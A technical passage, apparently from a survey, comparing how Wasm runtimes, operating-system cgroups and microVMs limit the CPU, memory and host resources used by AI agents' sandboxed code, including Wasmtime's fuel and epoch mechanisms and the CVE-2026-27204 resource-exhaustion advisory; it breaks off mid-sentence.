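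Start-up time also increases, but by less than the comparison with Docker suggests. *Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025) compares several kinds of isolation within one system. Creating a sandbox and running a tiny function took 109 microseconds with Wasm code translated into Rust and loaded into an existing process, and 539 microseconds with a separate process, a difference of less than half a millisecond. Neither figure includes the time to start Wasmtime or a Python interpreter.

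Supporters of operating system limits can reply that agents are rarely as small or as brief as Cloudflare's guests. The tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured took an average of 5.8 minutes with one model and 10.8 with the other, and the models' reasoning accounted for 40% to 45% of that time. At half a millisecond per new process, 100 tool calls that each started one would add only about 50 milliseconds. If agents need gigabytes at their peak, a few more megabytes per process hardly change how many agents fit on a machine. This argument is weaker for an agent that only runs short scripts in a 16 MiB interpreter, because the process is a larger part of the total.

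Wasm doesn't always save resources. In *Lumos* (2025), containers used less CPU and memory than the Wasm runtime WasmEdge on every workload. WasmEdge used up to 20 times as much CPU and 40 times as much memory, with the largest gaps when it interpreted code instead of compiling it beforehand. Using Wasmtime, Bauer and colleagues found that Wasm did better than Docker on short, I/O-heavy tasks but worse on heavy computation. Operators whose agents mostly run heavy computation may therefore have a smaller density advantage to lose than the objection implies.

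An operator can also run all of an agent's instances in one process instead of giving each instance its own. The operating system then limits the agent's total resources, and the runtime divides them among the instances. If one instance uses too much and the kernel kills the process, only that agent loses its work. Cloudflare already runs free-plan customers' programs in different processes from those of large businesses, and gives some programs their own process. It does this to contain flaws in V8 and attacks that read other customers' data, but an operator could also set resource limits on processes separated this way.

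Using cgroups requires some cooperation from the machine's administrator, who can give an application its own branch of the cgroup tree. The application can then divide that branch's resources among its agents, but it cannot raise the limit on the whole branch. Cgroups exist only on Linux, so a Python package such as Willison's cannot depend on them. On macOS or Windows, its developer would have to find other limits or rely on the runtime's.

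## The view that each agent needs its own kernel

Two agents in separate cgroups still send their system calls to the same Linux kernel. They share its work queues, its caches, and its locks, which let only one caller at a time change a shared record. If one agent keeps a lock busy, the other has to wait for it, even if both stay within their limits. Supporters of this view therefore want each agent to have its own kernel, in a microVM with fixed memory, a fixed number of processors, and its own virtual devices.

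Cloud companies use microVMs largely for security. *Aquifer* (2026), a paper on restoring microVMs from snapshots, points out that a single flaw in a shared kernel can compromise every customer on a server. A microVM exposes a much smaller interface to attack. The separation also helps limit resource use, because most of the kernel work an agent causes happens inside its own microVM.

### How a microVM limits an agent

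A virtual machine monitor, which is a program on the host, creates the microVM and provides its devices. Amazon's Firecracker is a widely used example. *Offering Microsecond-Scale Cross-VM Core Elasticity on Colocated Lightweight Virtual Machines* (Yan, 2026) explains that each virtual processor is an ordinary thread on the host, and that code in the microVM runs only while such a thread is on a physical core. Firecracker fixes the number of virtual processors at boot, so an agent with two of them can keep at most two cores busy with its own code, however many processes it starts.

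The microVM also has a set amount of memory, which its kernel and programs share, and a virtual disk of a set size. Its network traffic goes through a virtual interface, and the host can limit the speed of that traffic.

Suppose a script opens a huge number of files in a microVM with 1 GiB of memory. Each open file adds a record to a kernel table. That table takes up part of the microVM's 1 GiB, whereas with a shared kernel it would take up the host's memory. If the table grows too large, the microVM's kernel kills a process or crashes, but other agents keep running. This comes close to the protection KeyKOS offered. The host keeps some records for each microVM, but their size depends mostly on how the operator configured the microVM.

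The limit on processors also covers system calls, since the microVM's kernel handles them on the virtual processors. It does not cover work done on the host. When a script writes to a file, the microVM's kernel passes the data to the virtual disk, and the monitor then writes it to the real disk through the host's kernel. An operator can limit this work by putting the monitor in a cgroup.

### What agents still share

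Agents with separate kernels on the same machine still compete for its physical disk, network link and memory bandwidth.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, measured this competition on a machine with 24 virtual processors and 216 GB of memory. They recorded agents' model responses once and replayed them so that every test ran the same commands. In one coding benchmark, when a new task started every two seconds, the agents wrote about 200 MB per second to a disk with a limit of 207 MB per second. When tasks arrived 12 times as often, the average task took 6.4 times as long. These agents ran in containers, but microVMs on the same machine would have shared the same disk.

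Memory bandwidth is harder to divide because a limit on how much memory a program uses doesn't restrict how often the program reads and writes it. TideSand, by Li and colleagues, treats bandwidth as a separate resource and predicts each tool call's memory traffic as well as its processor use.

Competition for resources can do harm even when nothing crashes. An agent trying to speed up a program might ask for ten cores, get six, and conclude that its last change made the program slower. Li and colleagues found that overcommitting a machine raised some of the agents' final scores and lowered others. TideSand reduced the error in scores on AlgoTune, a benchmark for optimising code, by a factor of 19.

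A host can also run out of memory if it runs too many instances, even when each has a fixed memory size. *TenonAgent* (2026) reports tests with Firecracker on hosts with 8, 12 and 16 GB of memory. The baseline system succeeded in 20% to 70% of attempts because the host ran out of memory. All attempts succeeded when the host reclaimed memory from microVMs that were waiting for a model and gave it to those running tools.

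Reclaiming memory from a microVM is difficult, however. Wu, Liao and Gu (2026) explain in *Tide* that the host provides physical memory when a program first uses it, but often can't take it back when the program finishes. The host can move rarely used memory to disk, but can't tell whether that memory belongs to a waiting agent or a tool that has already exited. It can also shrink the microVM, but then the next test run may not have enough memory.

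A system called Tide puts each tool call's memory in its own region and tells the host when to discard it. In six tasks with three coding agents, this reduced the memory held over time by 34% to 45% and made the agents 1% to 5% slower. Tide relies on software inside the microVM to report what the host can reclaim. A hostile agent that interfered with those reports could keep its memory, but could not exceed the microVM's limit.

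### Why coding agents want a whole operating system

Even an operator who trusts a Wasm runtime's limits may need a microVM, because coding agents depend on ordinary Linux tools. In the 144 software tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured, shell commands took 98.8% of tool time with one model and 80.6% with the other. Much of that time was spent running tests, and about a tenth was spent installing packages.

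WASI fits this work poorly. It has no function for starting another process, so a shell or a test runner that launches other programs needs changes. Libraries that contain machine code need a separate Wasm build. The container images for these tasks averaged 3.5 GB, which gives some idea of how much software an operator would have to convert.

The operator also can't know in advance which packages an agent will need. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,833 sessions in which agents ran code over several turns. In 30.8% of them, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. One agent started by classifying product reviews and later needed other libraries to plot the results and find topics.

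These gaps have workarounds, such as Monperrus's Rust programs or the v86 prototype Willison describes, which gives an agent a real Linux shell. But v86 emulates a 32-bit PC, so it can't run software available only for 64-bit processors, and emulation slows programs down.

Many agents need none of this. Averaging a column in a CSV file requires only an interpreter and access to one folder, and ToolPro's programs need only one function that calls a service. The practical argument for microVMs is weak for agents that run short scripts, though it is strong for those that work on whole software projects.

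### How much coding agents use

Zheng and colleagues set no resource limits on their containers, which ran on a 24-core machine, and recorded resource use every second. Processor use averaged 13.2% of one core with one model and 7.6% with the other. Memory use was far less predictable. It peaked at anywhere from 197 MB to 4 GB depending on the task, and could change by 2.9 GB within a second. When the researchers ran one task three times, it took 222, 259 and 402 seconds, and the agent produced a different solution each time. Such variation makes it hard for an operator to choose a microVM's memory size before a task starts.

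Choi and colleagues found much lower figures for coding. Average memory use was between 2 and 73 MB, depending on the benchmark, and peak use between 9 and 156 MB. The difference is probably partly because Zheng and colleagues ran the agent program inside the container, where it used about 185 MB, while Choi and colleagues measured only the containers for the agent's tools. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports figures in between, with about 50 MB per container when idle and 200 MB at peak. At 200 MB each, 512 containers took up 5% of the memory of a 2 TB server.

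As with separate processes, the memory that a second kernel takes up therefore matters mainly for agents that run small scripts.

Agents that answer questions from a document collection use a search index, which took up as much as 98 GB in Choi and colleagues' tests, where all requests shared one copy. If each agent had its own copy in a microVM, the 216 GB machine would have room for only two agents. The index therefore has to stay in a shared service outside the microVMs, and that service needs its own limits on what each agent may request.

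Sandboxes also account for a growing share of the cost of running agents as model prices fall. Li and colleagues calculated that processors and memory for sandboxes made up 16%, 34% and 74% of the total cost with three OpenAI models on the same benchmark. With the cheapest models, doubling the memory of every sandbox could raise the total cost considerably.

### What companies and developers use now

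Commercial services for running agents' code mostly use microVMs. Wu and colleagues name Amazon's AgentCore and E2B as examples, and explain that services with many customers on one machine need a stronger boundary than a shared kernel can provide. Docker, best known for containers, has also adopted microVMs. Sekaran and Selajev explain in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* that each Docker Sandbox is a microVM with its own kernel and its own copy of Docker's container software. InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026) reports that Docker now also hosts these microVMs, and that developers use the same commands for hosted microVMs as for local ones.

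On personal computers, sandboxes of any kind are less common. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, mostly engineers, of whom 68 used coding agents. Of those 68, 38% were using a sandbox and just over half had never used one. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight complained about having to set everything up from scratch and eight about networking. Only four said the sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine. The survey was informal, but it suggests that inconvenience puts people off more than overhead does.

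Prasakis then built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for macOS, and tested it and four other sandboxes for 23 features that make a sandbox easier to use. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 tests, and the other three passed 12. He did not measure how much processor time or memory SideKernel adds.

SideKernel gives the agent direct access to the user's current folder, which is convenient but weakens the limit on disk space. Files the agent creates there take up space on the real disk, not on a fixed-size virtual disk. Any microVM that shares a folder this way needs a separate quota for it.

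*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026) compares two microVM products, Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox, with NVIDIA's OpenShell and with nono, which relies on the host kernel's own access restrictions. The company Prime Radiant released Willison's three prototypes in November 2026. One uses v86, another uses Apple Containers, and the third uses Microsoft's Quicksand with the QEMU emulator. All three use the same protocol, so a user can switch between them without changing the agent.

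### Start-up time and density

The usual reply to this view is that Wasm instances start faster and more of them fit on a machine. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (Fiasco, Besozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares start-up times for Wasmtime and Firecracker on a machine with eight cores and 16 GB of memory, using three Rust functions, each started 1,000 times. The Firecracker microVMs contained a unikernel, a minimal operating system built for a single program, so the results do not show how long full Linux would take to start.

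| Function | Wasmtime | Firecracker, devices already set up | Firecracker from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input | 5.6 ms | 30.1 ms | 94.1 ms |
| Computes a Mandelbrot set | 16.9 ms | 30.3 ms | 94.2 ms |
| Filters an image | 188.0 ms | 31.1 ms | 96.3 ms |

Wasmtime was much faster to start the simplest function but slowest to start the image filter, because it compiled the function and its image library at every start. Compiling modules beforehand avoids most of this delay. Firecracker also ran the image filter faster once started, taking 101 milliseconds compared with Wasmtime's 149.

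These differences, like the time to start a process, will hardly matter for a coding agent that works for several minutes, but they will matter for a service that starts a new sandbox for every short script.

Loading software can take far longer than either. Sivaraman and colleagues started a container with three Python packages, including PyTorch, on a machine without a copy of the image. The container took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the packages. A sandbox started from a snapshot with a package already in memory was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. *SpecBox* (2026) likewise notes that microVM snapshots can start in milliseconds, but connecting to tools and setting up the environment still cause delays.

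Newer microVMs have also closed much of the gap with Wasm. Yan's system, Hyperflux, starts in 1.37 milliseconds and takes up 3.2 MB, so 32 GB of memory would hold about 10,000 of them before they did any work, compared with roughly 70,000 empty functions in Faasm. *Nanvix* (2026) estimates that its small virtual machines could handle a recorded production workload with 20 to 100 times fewer servers than Firecracker. Much of the overhead critics object to therefore comes from the design of particular microVMs rather than from virtual machines as such.

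Microsoft's *Hyperlight Wasm* describes microVMs that have no operating system or virtual devices, only a block of memory and a processor. Leaving out the rest lets them start in one or two milliseconds, while a traditional virtual machine takes at least 125. But Microsoft acknowledges that existing applications typically need system calls, file systems and standard libraries, which these microVMs don't provide. A coding agent that needs a Linux shell therefore can't use one directly, which is the same drawback WASI has.

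### Running Wasm inside a microVM

An operator can also combine the two. Hyperlight Wasm runs Wasmtime inside one of Microsoft's bare microVMs, and programs compiled for WASI 0.2 can run there without any Hyperlight-specific code. A guest that breaks out of Wasmtime still has to break out of the microVM.

This combination does less to limit resource use. The microVM has no kernel, so code on the host has to carry out any call to use a file or a socket. In Microsoft's example of a small network server, the host opens the real socket. When Microsoft released Hyperlight Wasm, embedders had to write these host functions themselves. They also have to limit what the functions do, as they would with Wasmtime alone.

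Putting the Wasm runtime in a microVM with its own Linux kernel would deal with more of the problem. That kernel would handle the guest's file and network calls, and most of the work would count towards the microVM's limits. The agent could keep the microVM for the whole task and start a new Wasm instance for each short script. With the figures for Fiasco and colleagues' simplest function, starting one microVM and 100 Wasm instances would take

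94.1 ms + 100 × 5.6 ms = 654.1 ms,

compared with 9.4 seconds for 100 separate microVMs. Full Linux would probably add to both totals, but would add far more to the second. The runtime would limit each script, and the microVM would limit the agent as a whole.

The right number of layers also depends on what the agent is for. In *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026), a security engineer suggests that a ready-made sandbox may be enough for a coding agent on a developer's own machine. For evaluations of agents' hacking abilities, the engineer recommends a set of security systems and prefers several nested layers with monitoring throughout.

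The three views differ in what their limits count, what they miss and what they cost:

| Where the limits are | What they count | What they miss | What they cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasm runtime only | Wasm instructions, linear memory and any host calls the embedder chooses to count | Processor time and memory the host uses for calls, unless the embedder limits them separately | Little start-up time or memory, but programs have to work with WASI |
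| Wasm runtime and operating system | Also the process's time in the kernel, most of its memory and, with quotas, its disk space | Kernel work that Linux does not charge to the process, and differences between instances in one process | More memory and processor time for separate processes, and dependence on Linux for cgroups |
| A separate kernel for each agent | Virtual processors, all memory inside the microVM and space on its virtual disk | Competition for disk speed, the network link and memory bandwidth, and some of the host's work for virtual devices | Slower start-up with a full operating system, memory for another kernel, and memory that is hard to reclaim |

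## Whether CPU limits cover time spent in host calls

Neither of Wasmtime's CPU limits can stop a guest in the middle of a host call. Fuel counts almost none of the work the host does during the call, and epoch interruption counts the time but takes effect only when the call returns. To stop a guest sooner, an operator needs a timeout in the application that embeds the runtime.

### How fuel works

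An embedder must enable fuel before compiling a module, because the compiler builds the counting into the guest's machine code. The fuel budget belongs to a store, Wasmtime's container for one or more instances and the host's data about them. According to Wasmtime's documentation, a store starts with no fuel, so a guest stops immediately unless the embedder adds some.

Most instructions cost one unit. A few, such as those that only mark the start of a block or a loop, cost nothing. Entering a function costs one unit, so even an empty function uses some fuel. In one of Wasmtime's own tests, a function executes two instructions to set a counter to ten, then goes ten times round a loop of five instructions. It uses

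1 + 2 + 10 × 5 = 53 units.

Updating the count after every instruction would be slow. The compiler's source code, in Wasmtime's *func environ.rs*, shows a cheaper method:

1. The compiler adds up the cost of each run of instructions that the guest always executes together.
2. At the end of the run, where the guest may branch, call another function or return, the compiler inserts code that adds the whole amount to the count.
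3. At the start of every function and every pass through a loop, it inserts a check for remaining fuel.
4. If no fuel remains, the guest's code calls the runtime, which stops or pauses the guest.

The count has to be somewhere the guest can't change it. In *Feature request* (Crichton, Dayal and colleagues, 2025), one participant objects to keeping it inside the guest's module because the guest could then alter its own budget. Wasmtime keeps the count in the runtime's data, where the compiled code updates it without calling the host.

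A guest can run slightly past zero fuel because the checks come only at certain points. It still stops at the same point every time, since neither the count nor the position of the checks depends on the clock or the machine's load. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* makes an exception for programs that vary between runs for other reasons, as a script that uses random numbers might. For other programs, an operator can reproduce a failure by rerunning the script with the same input and fuel.

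After a trap, such as an out-of-bounds access, the fuel budget still applies, but the guest may have used slightly more or less fuel than the store records. An operator who charges agents for fuel, or adds it up over a whole task, should therefore start a new store after a trap.

### What a unit of fuel is worth

The amount of processor time a unit of fuel allows varies. fitzgen (2024), a Wasmtime maintainer, explains that an optimising compiler may turn the same Wasm instruction into different machine code depending on the surrounding instructions. Reading from memory also takes far longer when the data isn't in the processor's cache. Monperrus's budget of 20 billion units lasts 20 seconds if a guest executes one billion Wasm instructions per second, but only five seconds if it executes four billion per second.

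Some runtimes let the embedder assign a weight to each instruction. In *Fine grain control over fuel cons*, fuzing (2025) wanted to move a product from Wasmer to Wasmtime but needed to give more weight to computationally demanding instructions, as Wasmer allows. In Wasmer's example of this feature, execution fails once the total weight of the executed instructions exceeds a limit.

Wasmtime has since added its own table of how much fuel each instruction uses. According to its documentation, it can also deduct fuel per byte for instructions whose work depends on the amount of data, so copying a megabyte within linear memory can use more fuel than copying a kilobyte.

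The Internet Computer, a blockchain platform that runs Wasm programs, also counts instructions. Its counter starts at a limit and falls at each function entry and loop. *new webassembly instrumentation* describes the same problem, that some instructions take longer than others. A round finishes early if most of its instructions are light, and can keep users waiting if most are heavy.

Assigning more accurate fuel values to Wasm instructions doesn't account for the host's work. Replying to Parsons (2022) in *Fuel and async execution*, Wasmtime developers explain that a host call uses one unit of fuel, for the call instruction, unless the host function deducts more. For example, an embedder could write a database function that deducts 1,000 units for each row it reads. seL4 similarly counts a server's time against its clients, but its kernel measures that time. A Wasmtime embedder has to estimate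 how much fuel to deduct and add the deduction to every host function the guest can call. Hostcall fuel limits how much data a guest can pass to the host in one call and doesn't affect how long the call can run.

### How epoch interruption works

With epoch interruption, guests check a clock instead of counting instructions. The clock is a counter shared by all guests on the same engine, the part of Wasmtime that holds the compiler and its settings. The embedder advances the counter by one tick at regular intervals, usually from a separate thread, and sets each store's deadline as a number of ticks from the counter's current value. The guest's compiled code compares the counter with the deadline at the start of every function and on every pass through a loop.

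Checks in loops alone would not be enough, because a program without loops can still run for a very long time if its functions call one another often enough. With both kinds of check, a guest's own code can normally run no longer between checks than it takes to go through one function's instructions once.

Suppose the embedder advances the counter every 10 milliseconds and gives a guest a deadline of 100 ticks. The counter is at 5,000 when the guest starts, so the deadline is 5,100. The guest then enters an endless loop that makes no host calls. The first tick comes within 10 milliseconds and the hundredth comes 990 milliseconds after the first. On its next pass through the loop, the guest finds that the deadline has arrived and stops. It has run for about

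100 × 10 ms = 1,000 ms = 1 second.

If the machine is so busy that the thread advancing the counter falls behind, the guest runs for longer.

Monperrus's objection to time limits applies here, since the guest gets less done in a second on a busy machine. But a deadline still limits running time when each instruction takes unusually long, which a fuel budget doesn't account for. Datasette's plugin sensibly sets both limits.

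Epoch checks slow a guest down by about 10%, according to *Interrupting Wasm Execution*. The slowdown varies by program, and fitzgen and posborne discuss benchmarks that ran roughly 2% to 15% faster with the checks switched off. Fuel slows guests more. Some workloads ran about twice as fast with epochs as with fuel when cfallin (2022) introduced epochs to Wasmtime in *Add epoch-based interruption for coop*. The difference was greatest for programs that branch a lot, such as a Wasm build of SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine. An agent's Python interpreter probably behaves similarly. The code sizes below come from cfallin's test with SpiderMonkey.

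| | Fuel | Epoch interruption |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Wasm instructions | Elapsed time |
| Same stopping point every time | Yes | No |
| Speed | In some tests, two to three times slower than with epochs | About 10% slower than with no checks |
| Compiled code, 54 MB without checks | 68 MB, or 26% more | 62 MB, or 15% more |
| Time in host calls | One unit per call by default | Counts it, but can't stop the guest until the call returns |

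Wasmtime's developers are working on a check that slows the guest less. Where an ordinary epoch check compares two numbers, the new one reads from a particular page of memory. To interrupt the guest, the host makes that page inaccessible, and the failed read returns control to the runtime. erikrose, who proposed this version in spring 2026, reported that ordinary epoch checks slowed SpiderMonkey by 14.4% and the new reads by 2.8%. The feature is unfinished, and it wouldn't interrupt a host call either, because the guest does these reads only while running its own code.

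Wasm code itself can also overrun a deadline, because Wasmtime checks the epoch only once for an instruction that copies a large block of memory, before the copy starts. Wasmtime's documentation therefore recommends capping the guest's memory wherever time limits must be strict. At an assumed speed of 10 GiB per second, copying all 16 MiB of a Datasette interpreter's memory would take less than two milliseconds. Copying the 128 GiB memory that the documentation gives as an extreme case would take almost 13 seconds.

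### Stopping a guest or pausing it

When a guest runs out of time, the embedder can have Wasmtime either stop it or pause it. Stopping it raises a trap, after which the guest can't resume, and its variables and any unfinished work in linear memory are lost. Pausing it, or yielding, keeps all of this and lets the host resume the guest later. The embedder can also supply a function that chooses each time from the options in Wasmtime's *UpdateDeadline*, which are to stop the guest, extend the deadline and continue, or yield first and then extend it.

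Stopping works well for short scripts, because a script that averages a column and hasn't finished after several seconds has probably gone wrong, and the agent can run it again. Yielding suits long-running agents, which keep their work while other guests run. It also matters when guests run as asynchronous tasks, which share threads by giving up control when they wait. According to Wasmtime's documentation, an untrusted guest that never yields could block all the other tasks.

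However, yielding alone does not limit a guest's total CPU time, and neither does a CPU cgroup. Fuel has separate settings for the total and the interval between yields. With a total of a billion units and an interval of 10 million, a guest gets about 100 turns before it stops. Fallin, a Wasmtime maintainer, suggests in spino17 and Fallin (2024) giving a long-running guest the largest possible total and relying on the interval. That works for a guest the operator trusts, but an agent's code on a shared machine still needs a finite total. With epochs, the embedder can enforce a total by counting the guest's turns.

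An operator may also want to limit an agent's share of the processor. In *How to limit guest code execution* (matthew-a-thomas, 2026), cfallin recommends doing this by measuring elapsed time and using fuel or epochs only to regain control at regular intervals. For example, an application could allow each agent 40 milliseconds in every second, which is 4% of a core, and make an agent that has used its time wait until the next second begins. Twenty such agents would use at most 80% of the core, leaving 20% for the host.

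This works much like the budget and period in seL4. Unlike fuel, it also counts time spent in any host function that runs on the guest's thread during the guest's turn. But it doesn't count work that the host has moved to another thread, and the application can't end the turn while a host function is running on the guest's thread.

### A sleep that outlasted its deadline

*Ability for Epoch Cancelation to C* (KennanHunter, August 2024), filed as Wasmtime issue 9188, reported the problem with host calls. A short C program called a host function to sleep for ten seconds. Wasmtime checked the deadline before and after the sleep but not during it, so the guest slept for the full ten seconds even if its deadline passed in that time. KennanHunter asked for a way to make imported functions respond to epochs, because applications that run untrusted code need a dependable timeout.

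Suppose the guest has the one-second deadline from the earlier example and starts its ten-second sleep after 0.2 seconds. The call doesn't return until 10.2 seconds, so the guest reaches its next check and stops 9.2 seconds late. A fuel budget might not stop it at all, since the guest executes very few instructions to request a sleep of any length.

A sleeping guest uses almost no processor time, so issue 9188 doesn't show a guest exhausting the CPU. The guest does hold its memory and, if the host function blocks, a thread. The same gap matters more when a guest calls a host function that does heavy computation, because the processor is busy throughout and neither fuel nor epochs can interrupt the work.

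The maintainer alexcrichton replied that fuel and epochs apply only to running Wasm code by design, and that Wasmtime can't cancel arbitrary Rust code in the host. Stopping a host function at a deadline could interrupt an update to a shared record and leave the record damaged for every other guest. In May 2025, alexcrichton closed the issue as "working as intended". Wasmtime's documentation now warns that neither mechanism helps when a guest is blocked in a host call.

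### Asynchronous host calls with a timeout

The maintainers' remedy is to use asynchronous host functions, which let the application set a waiting guest aside, and to put a timeout around the whole run. For a guest that requests a ten-second sleep under a one-second limit, this works as follows:

1. The application starts the guest as an asynchronous task and puts a one-second timeout around it.
2. The guest calls the sleep function. The host sets a timer and suspends the guest, and the thread is free to run other guests.
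3. After one second the timeout expires, and the application discards the task.
4. Wasmtime cancels the call and runs no more of the guest's code. The application can then free the instance.

Operators need epoch interruption for the guest's own code as well as a timeout for its host calls. A guest in an endless loop never waits for anything, so the application can't check whether the timeout has expired. If the guest yields at an epoch deadline every few milliseconds, the application can check then.

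The host functions also have to be asynchronous in practice. Some functions in Wasmtime's *wasi-common 45.0.1*, a separate library of WASI functions, have an asynchronous signature but block the thread until the operating system finishes, so a timeout on the same thread can't take effect during the call. In 2024, alexcrichton also noted that asynchronous calls were hard to use from languages other than Rust, because not every language's Wasmtime library fully supported them. That is a concern for Python applications such as Willison's.

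Even a properly asynchronous function may start work that can't be cancelled. Opening a file can block, according to Wasmtime's source code, so Wasmtime's main WASI library runs that operation on a separate thread using Tokio, a Rust library for asynchronous programs. Tokio's documentation states that such an operation can't be aborted once it has started.

A timeout limits how long a guest waits for a host call, but it may not stop the host's work. If a guest opens a file on a network drive that takes 30 seconds to respond, and the application ends the guest after one second, the thread stays busy for another 29 seconds. An operator who allows each agent four operations at a time should therefore count each operation until it finishes, even if the guest that requested it no longer exists. An operator who gives each agent its own process can still kill that process if a host function never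 finishes.

### What WASI 0.3 changes

WASI 0.3 suits this remedy better than earlier versions did because it makes sleeping and nearly all file operations asynchronous. Bytecode Alliance's *Native Async with WASI 0.3* explains that a call to an asynchronous function may suspend before producing a result.

The new version doesn't set any time limits, though. A guest sleeps by passing a duration to the host, and WASI defines no maximum, so the embedder still has to put a timeout around the call. Even with an asynchronous interface, a file operation may occupy a host thread that the timeout can't free.

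WASI 0.3 also makes it more important to limit the number of unfinished operations, since a guest can more easily keep several going at once and a timeout on each one doesn't limit how many the host runs at the same time. A runtime can support 0.2 and 0.3 side by side, so an operator who accepts both has to make sure that timeouts work for both sets of host functions.

### Compiling code that an agent has just written

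Neither fuel nor an epoch deadline limits the work of compiling a module to machine code, which the host does before the guest's first instruction. Crabbox, a project that uses fuel to set budgets for tests written in Go, starts measuring just before it creates the instance, so its figure includes the Go program's start-up but not compilation or the search for a cached copy.

Wasmtime's security policy, *What is considered a security vulnerability?*, also treats compilation differently from execution. A denial of service while a guest runs is a vulnerability if it affects a platform or feature with the highest level of support. For example, a guest might crash the host process, or loop forever without yielding even though the embedder has set up fuel to make it yield. A denial of service during compilation, such as a module sending the compiler into an endless loop, is a bug the developers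 want to fix but not a vulnerability. Memory errors in the compiler do count as vulnerabilities.

This distinction matters little to an operator who compiles one trusted Python interpreter and reuses it for every script. It matters much more when agents write Rust, as they do in Monperrus's prototype and ToolPro, because each new program produces a new module. Even ToolPro's programs, which were not written to overload anything, took longer to compile than to run. The host also runs two compilers for each program, the Rust compiler and the runtime's own.

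An operator can limit both by running them in a separate process with a timeout and operating system limits on CPU and memory. Rejecting very large source files and modules reduces the work further. The main application can then load the machine code, but it has to trust the process that produced the code, since machine code doesn't have Wasm's restrictions.

Wasmtime's Winch compiler compiles faster because it spends less time on optimisation, but according to Wasmtime's documentation it doesn't work with epoch interruption. An embedder who chose Winch would therefore have to limit the guest's running time in some other way.

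## Whether memory limits cover memory the host allocates

A cap on linear memory does not cover memory the host process allocates on the guest's behalf, such as for open files, network requests and copied strings. Until February 2026, Wasmtime left much of this memory unlimited. It now has several limits, but none covers the total the host allocates for one instance.

### How the runtime caps linear memory

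Linear memory grows in pages of 64 KiB, so a cap of 64 MiB is

64 MiB ÷ 64 KiB = 1,024 pages.

A guest that needs more memory executes an instruction asking for a number of extra pages. Wasmtime's *limits.rs*, the source file for this feature, lets the embedder attach a limiter to the store. Before each growth, Wasmtime gives the limiter the memory's current size, the size the guest wants and any maximum already set. The limiter then does one of three things:

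- It approves the request. The growth can still fail if it exceeds the memory's own maximum or if the operating system has no memory to give.
- It refuses. The instruction returns −1, and the guest carries on with the memory it has.
- It raises an error, which stops the guest with a trap.

Willison's CPython interpreter occupied 160 pages. Suppose it runs under a 64 MiB cap, which is 1,024 pages. If it requests 400 more pages, the total would be 560 pages, or 35 MiB, and the limiter allows it. If it later requests another 500, the total would be 1,060 pages, and the limiter refuses. The interpreter can then report a memory error to the script, which may be able to process its data in smaller pieces. If the request caused a trap instead, the script's work would be lost, but a developer could see exactly which line requested too much memory.

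Wasmtime's built-in limiter allows each store up to 10,000 instances, 10,000 linear memories and 10,000 tables by default, and it doesn't limit the size of the memories or tables unless the embedder sets a limit. A table is a list of references, mostly to functions, that a guest can choose from while it runs. Tables are separate from linear memory, and each element is the size of a pointer, which is 8 bytes on a 64-bit machine. A table with a million elements therefore uses about 8 MB that a cap on linear memory doesn't cover.

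The size limits apply to each memory and each table separately. With a cap of 64 MiB, a module that declares four linear memories can use 256 MiB. An embedder who runs only a Python interpreter can usually prevent this by allowing one memory per store. Another solution is a custom limiter that keeps a running total for the store and approves a request only if

total + (requested size − current size) ≤ limit.

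A limiter can also be asynchronous, so that a guest waits for an answer without blocking a thread. An application could use this to delay a request for memory until another guest finishes and frees some, much as TideSand holds back demanding commands. The delay needs a timeout, because guests that each hold memory while waiting for more could otherwise wait forever.

The embedder has to attach the limiter before creating any instances, since it has no effect on memory that a store already holds. The limiter also doesn't yet cover shared memories, which several threads can use at once, so an embedder who relies on it shouldn't allow them.

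Finished instances can take up memory too. Wasmtime frees an instance only when the application discards the whole store. An application that runs each script in a new instance within the same store therefore uses more memory with every script. Creating a new store for each script avoids this.

### Memory outside the cap

The limiter covers only what the guest allocates. Wasmtime doesn't use it to track the runtime's own records or any memory the embedder's code allocates.

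The script that averages a column in a CSV file shows where this other memory comes from. When the script opens the file, the host has to store the state behind the new handle, including the open file and what the guest may do with it. When the script reads from the file, the host may need a buffer to hold the data until it reaches linear memory. The runtime also copies any text that a component passes to a host function, so two copies exist for a while.

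All of this comes from the host's heap, the memory that a program requests from the operating system as it runs. Every instance in the process shares that heap. The runtime can refuse a guest's request for too much linear memory, which affects only that guest. But if the heap runs out, a Rust program such as Wasmtime aborts by default, stopping every instance in the process.

The guest's memory use is also a poor guide to the host's. A handle takes 4 bytes in the guest. If the host's record for each handle takes 200 bytes, a guest that stores 100,000 handles uses 0.4 MB of linear memory and 20 MB of the host's heap. A 16 MiB cap on linear memory would not prevent this.

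### The February 2026 advisory

On 24 February 2026, Wasmtime's developers published an advisory about this problem, CVE-2026-27204. They had known about part of it since August 2025, when dicej (2025) pointed out in *Add configurable limit for max nu* that every handle a guest creates uses host memory and that enough handles could overwhelm the host. dicej proposed a default limit that embedders could change, like the ones for instances and tables.

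The advisory covers much more than handles. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026), which reproduces the text, it groups together all the ways known at the time in which a guest could exhaust the host's resources through WASI:

- Guests could create any number of handles.
- For some input and output operations, the host allocated a buffer of whatever size the guest chose.
- Some functions made the host hold any amount of data for the guest.
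- Guests could pass values of any size to the host, which copied them. In some situations the copies grew with the square of the size of the original data, so they could be far larger than the guest's linear memory.

The effects ranged from slowing down the host to crashing it, but the flaws didn't let a guest read or change anyone else's data. They affected WASI 0.1 and 0.2. Fixing only one flaw would have left the others open, so the developers added four limits at once.

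| Limit | What it restricts | Default in Wasmtime 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Handles | Number of resources a guest can create for itself | 1 million |
| Hostcall fuel | Data a guest can copy to the host in one call | 128 MiB |
| Random data | Size of one reply from WASI's random number functions | 64 MiB |
| HTTP headers | Size of the headers of one request or response | 32 KiB |

Hostcall fuel is the broadest of these because it applies to every function a component can call, whether it belongs to WASI or to the embedder. It works as follows:

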